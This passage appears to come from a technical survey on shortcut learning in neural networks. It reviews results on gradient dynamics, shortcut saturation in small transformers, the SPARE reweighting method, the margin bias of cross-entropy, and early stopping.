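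The loss also explains this. Suppose the core feature pushes the logit toward the correct answer by γ, and the shortcut adds s to that when it agrees with the label and subtracts s when it contradicts it. Qiu and colleagues write that the best value of s approaches zero as γ grows without limit, but minimizing their formula gives half the starting value, ½ log((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of contradicting examples. With 10% contradicting examples, s falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and with 40% it falls from 0.41 to 0.20. When γ is 15, a shortcut contribution of 1.1 is harmless because the logit is either 13.9 or 16.1, and both have the right sign. A network can therefore keep a shortcut permanently without the shortcut determining any of its answers.

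The same order can appear in image data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned the colour quickly, and that the digit became dominant only later.

### Shortcut saturation in small transformers

With a fixed training set, a network can take a long time to learn the harder feature, and it may not learn it at all. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. They trained on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs with AdamW, then tested on sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 runs reached 100% accuracy on this test at any point.

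| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

A stronger shortcut thus helped the two-layer networks find the true rule but kept most of the one-layer networks from finding it. Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit to "shortcut saturation", in which the examples that fit the shortcut lose their gradients and those that contradict it dominate. Barsbey and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for large learning rates.

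The gradient measurements give this explanation only weak support. In the stuck one-layer, one-head networks, when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the gradient from examples that contradicted the shortcut was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples. A network that uses only the shortcut, and whose logit has its best value, log 9, would have a ratio of 9, so a large ratio can mean that the network is stuck. The ratio averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks, but Chou and Hoang measured it at the end of training, so learning the rule may have raised the ratio, rather than a high ratio helping the networks learn the rule.

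Another possible explanation is that the shortcut gives the network a first step. The largest number is one of the five the network has to add, and it predicts the label only when the data are imbalanced. Learning its parity first could make the full rule easier to find. In a variant with three classes and the first number as the shortcut, two-layer networks succeeded in 80% to 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% or 50% of the time, but never when it was right 33% of the time and so gave no information. This result fits both explanations.

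The effects also depend on the task. When the numbers went up to 10 instead of 19, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs, even on balanced data. In a three-class task where the largest number was the shortcut, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer setting in 27%.

### Separating the examples early in training

The early dominance of a shortcut can help researchers find the examples that contradict it. Yang, Gan, Dziugaite and Mirzasoleiman proved that each feature's contribution to the output at first grows in proportion to time. For the core feature of a class, the growth rate is proportional to

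(feature strength)² × (the class's share of all examples)

For the shortcut, the second factor is the share of all examples that have the shortcut and belong to this class, minus the share that have it and belong to the other class.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the shortcut is right 95% of the time. The second factor is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the shortcut. If the shortcut's squared strength is 4 and the core feature's is 1, the shortcut contributes 1.8 for every 0.5 from the core feature. The output for a class +1 example is proportional to 2.3 if its shortcut matches its class and −1.3 if it has the other class's shortcut. Random noise in the inputs spreads out the outputs within each group, but most examples can still be separated if the gap between the groups is large enough.

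The second theorem describes a slightly later point in training, when the linear part of the network has converged. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare, the core feature's contribution on ordinary examples is then at most about √2 times the shortcut's noise-to-signal ratio divided by the core feature's. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, that limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. As training continues, the network can fit a small group of contradicting examples by memorizing them.

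Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, groups the examples of each class by the network's output after one or two epochs, then restarts training and samples the smaller groups more often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. They used group labels in the validation data to choose the epoch for these tests.

SPARE depends on the network learning the shortcut well before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that networks learned staircase features at the same time, without clearly separate phases. They tested SPARE and a similar method, which collects an early network's mistakes, on staircase data and a harder version of the stacked images. The examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with those that actually contradicted the shortcut; fewer than half of the examples in the two sets combined were in both. Giving the selected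 examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

### Cross-entropy's preference for large margins

More training can also move a network towards using the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a linear classifier in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One input always equalled the label. A second input, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training. Another 298 inputs contained only noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut usually disagreed with the label. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was still below 50%.

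On separable data like these, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a logit of at least 1 on the correct side. A classifier that uses only the perfect input needs a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the examples it fits, and this adds only 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights.

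The classifier can then fit the exceptions using their noise inputs. If there are 10 exceptions, raising their logits from −1 to 1 adds roughly 4 × 10/300, or 0.13, to the squared norm of the weights. (This ignores the effect of the noise weights on the other examples.) The total of 0.14 is far below the squared norm of 1 needed to use the perfect input. Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when there are few exceptions, there are many noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough. Training longer only brings the classifier closer to this solution.

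Both features need just one threshold, so simplicity can't explain the preference. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training, and that the tendency towards a large margin explains why a network doesn't correct itself later.

They propose losses that favour equal logits on all examples instead. In the linear task, when there are more examples than inputs, any classifier with exactly equal logits uses only the perfect feature. Two of their four losses add a penalty that grows with the size of the logit, and one of these is the spectral decoupling of Pezeshki and colleagues. The other two change the logistic loss so that it rises again once the logit passes a threshold. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

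| Data | Cross-entropy, tuned with group labels | Four new losses, tuned with group labels | Cross-entropy, tuned without them | Four new losses, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses did better than cross-entropy on every dataset, though some results varied widely between runs (9.4 points for the first CelebA figure).

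Controlling the margin doesn't always remove the preference, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed for linear networks. In their model, the examples form clusters, and those with the shortcut form the largest ones. With squared error, which also penalizes outputs that are too large, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

πμ / (σ² + πμ²)

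where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ its distance from the origin and σ² the average variance within clusters. If σ² is zero, the cluster's share makes no difference. If μ and σ² are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05.

The two results are compatible because the data differ. The perfect feature in Puli and colleagues' data has no noise, so equal logits are possible. When every feature varies, equal logits are impossible, and the more common feature keeps its advantage.

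### When to stop training

Early stopping helps when the network would otherwise memorize exceptions or become too confident in a shortcut. The best cross-entropy network that Puli and colleagues found on CelebA came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and weight decay. Its loss was still about 0.4 on both the examples that fit the shortcut and those that didn't. Early stopping also helps when the network uses the complex feature first and shifts towards the shortcut later, as in the longer SGD run on digits with a faint pixel.

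A network that would eventually learn the complex feature stays biased toward the simple one if training stops too early. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers, accuracy on the contradicting examples began to recover after a few hundred epochs in some cases and more than 10,000 in others. Until then, the network's answers followed the shortcut, and its accuracy on ordinary examples did not show whether it would recover.

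The improvement may also be temporary. With stronger weight decay and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% accuracy on examples that contradicted the shortcut, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to about the accuracy expected from using the shortcut. Choosing when to stop training therefore requires test examples on which the features disagree. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with cross-entropy was 15 points lower when the stopping point and other settings were chosen without group labels.
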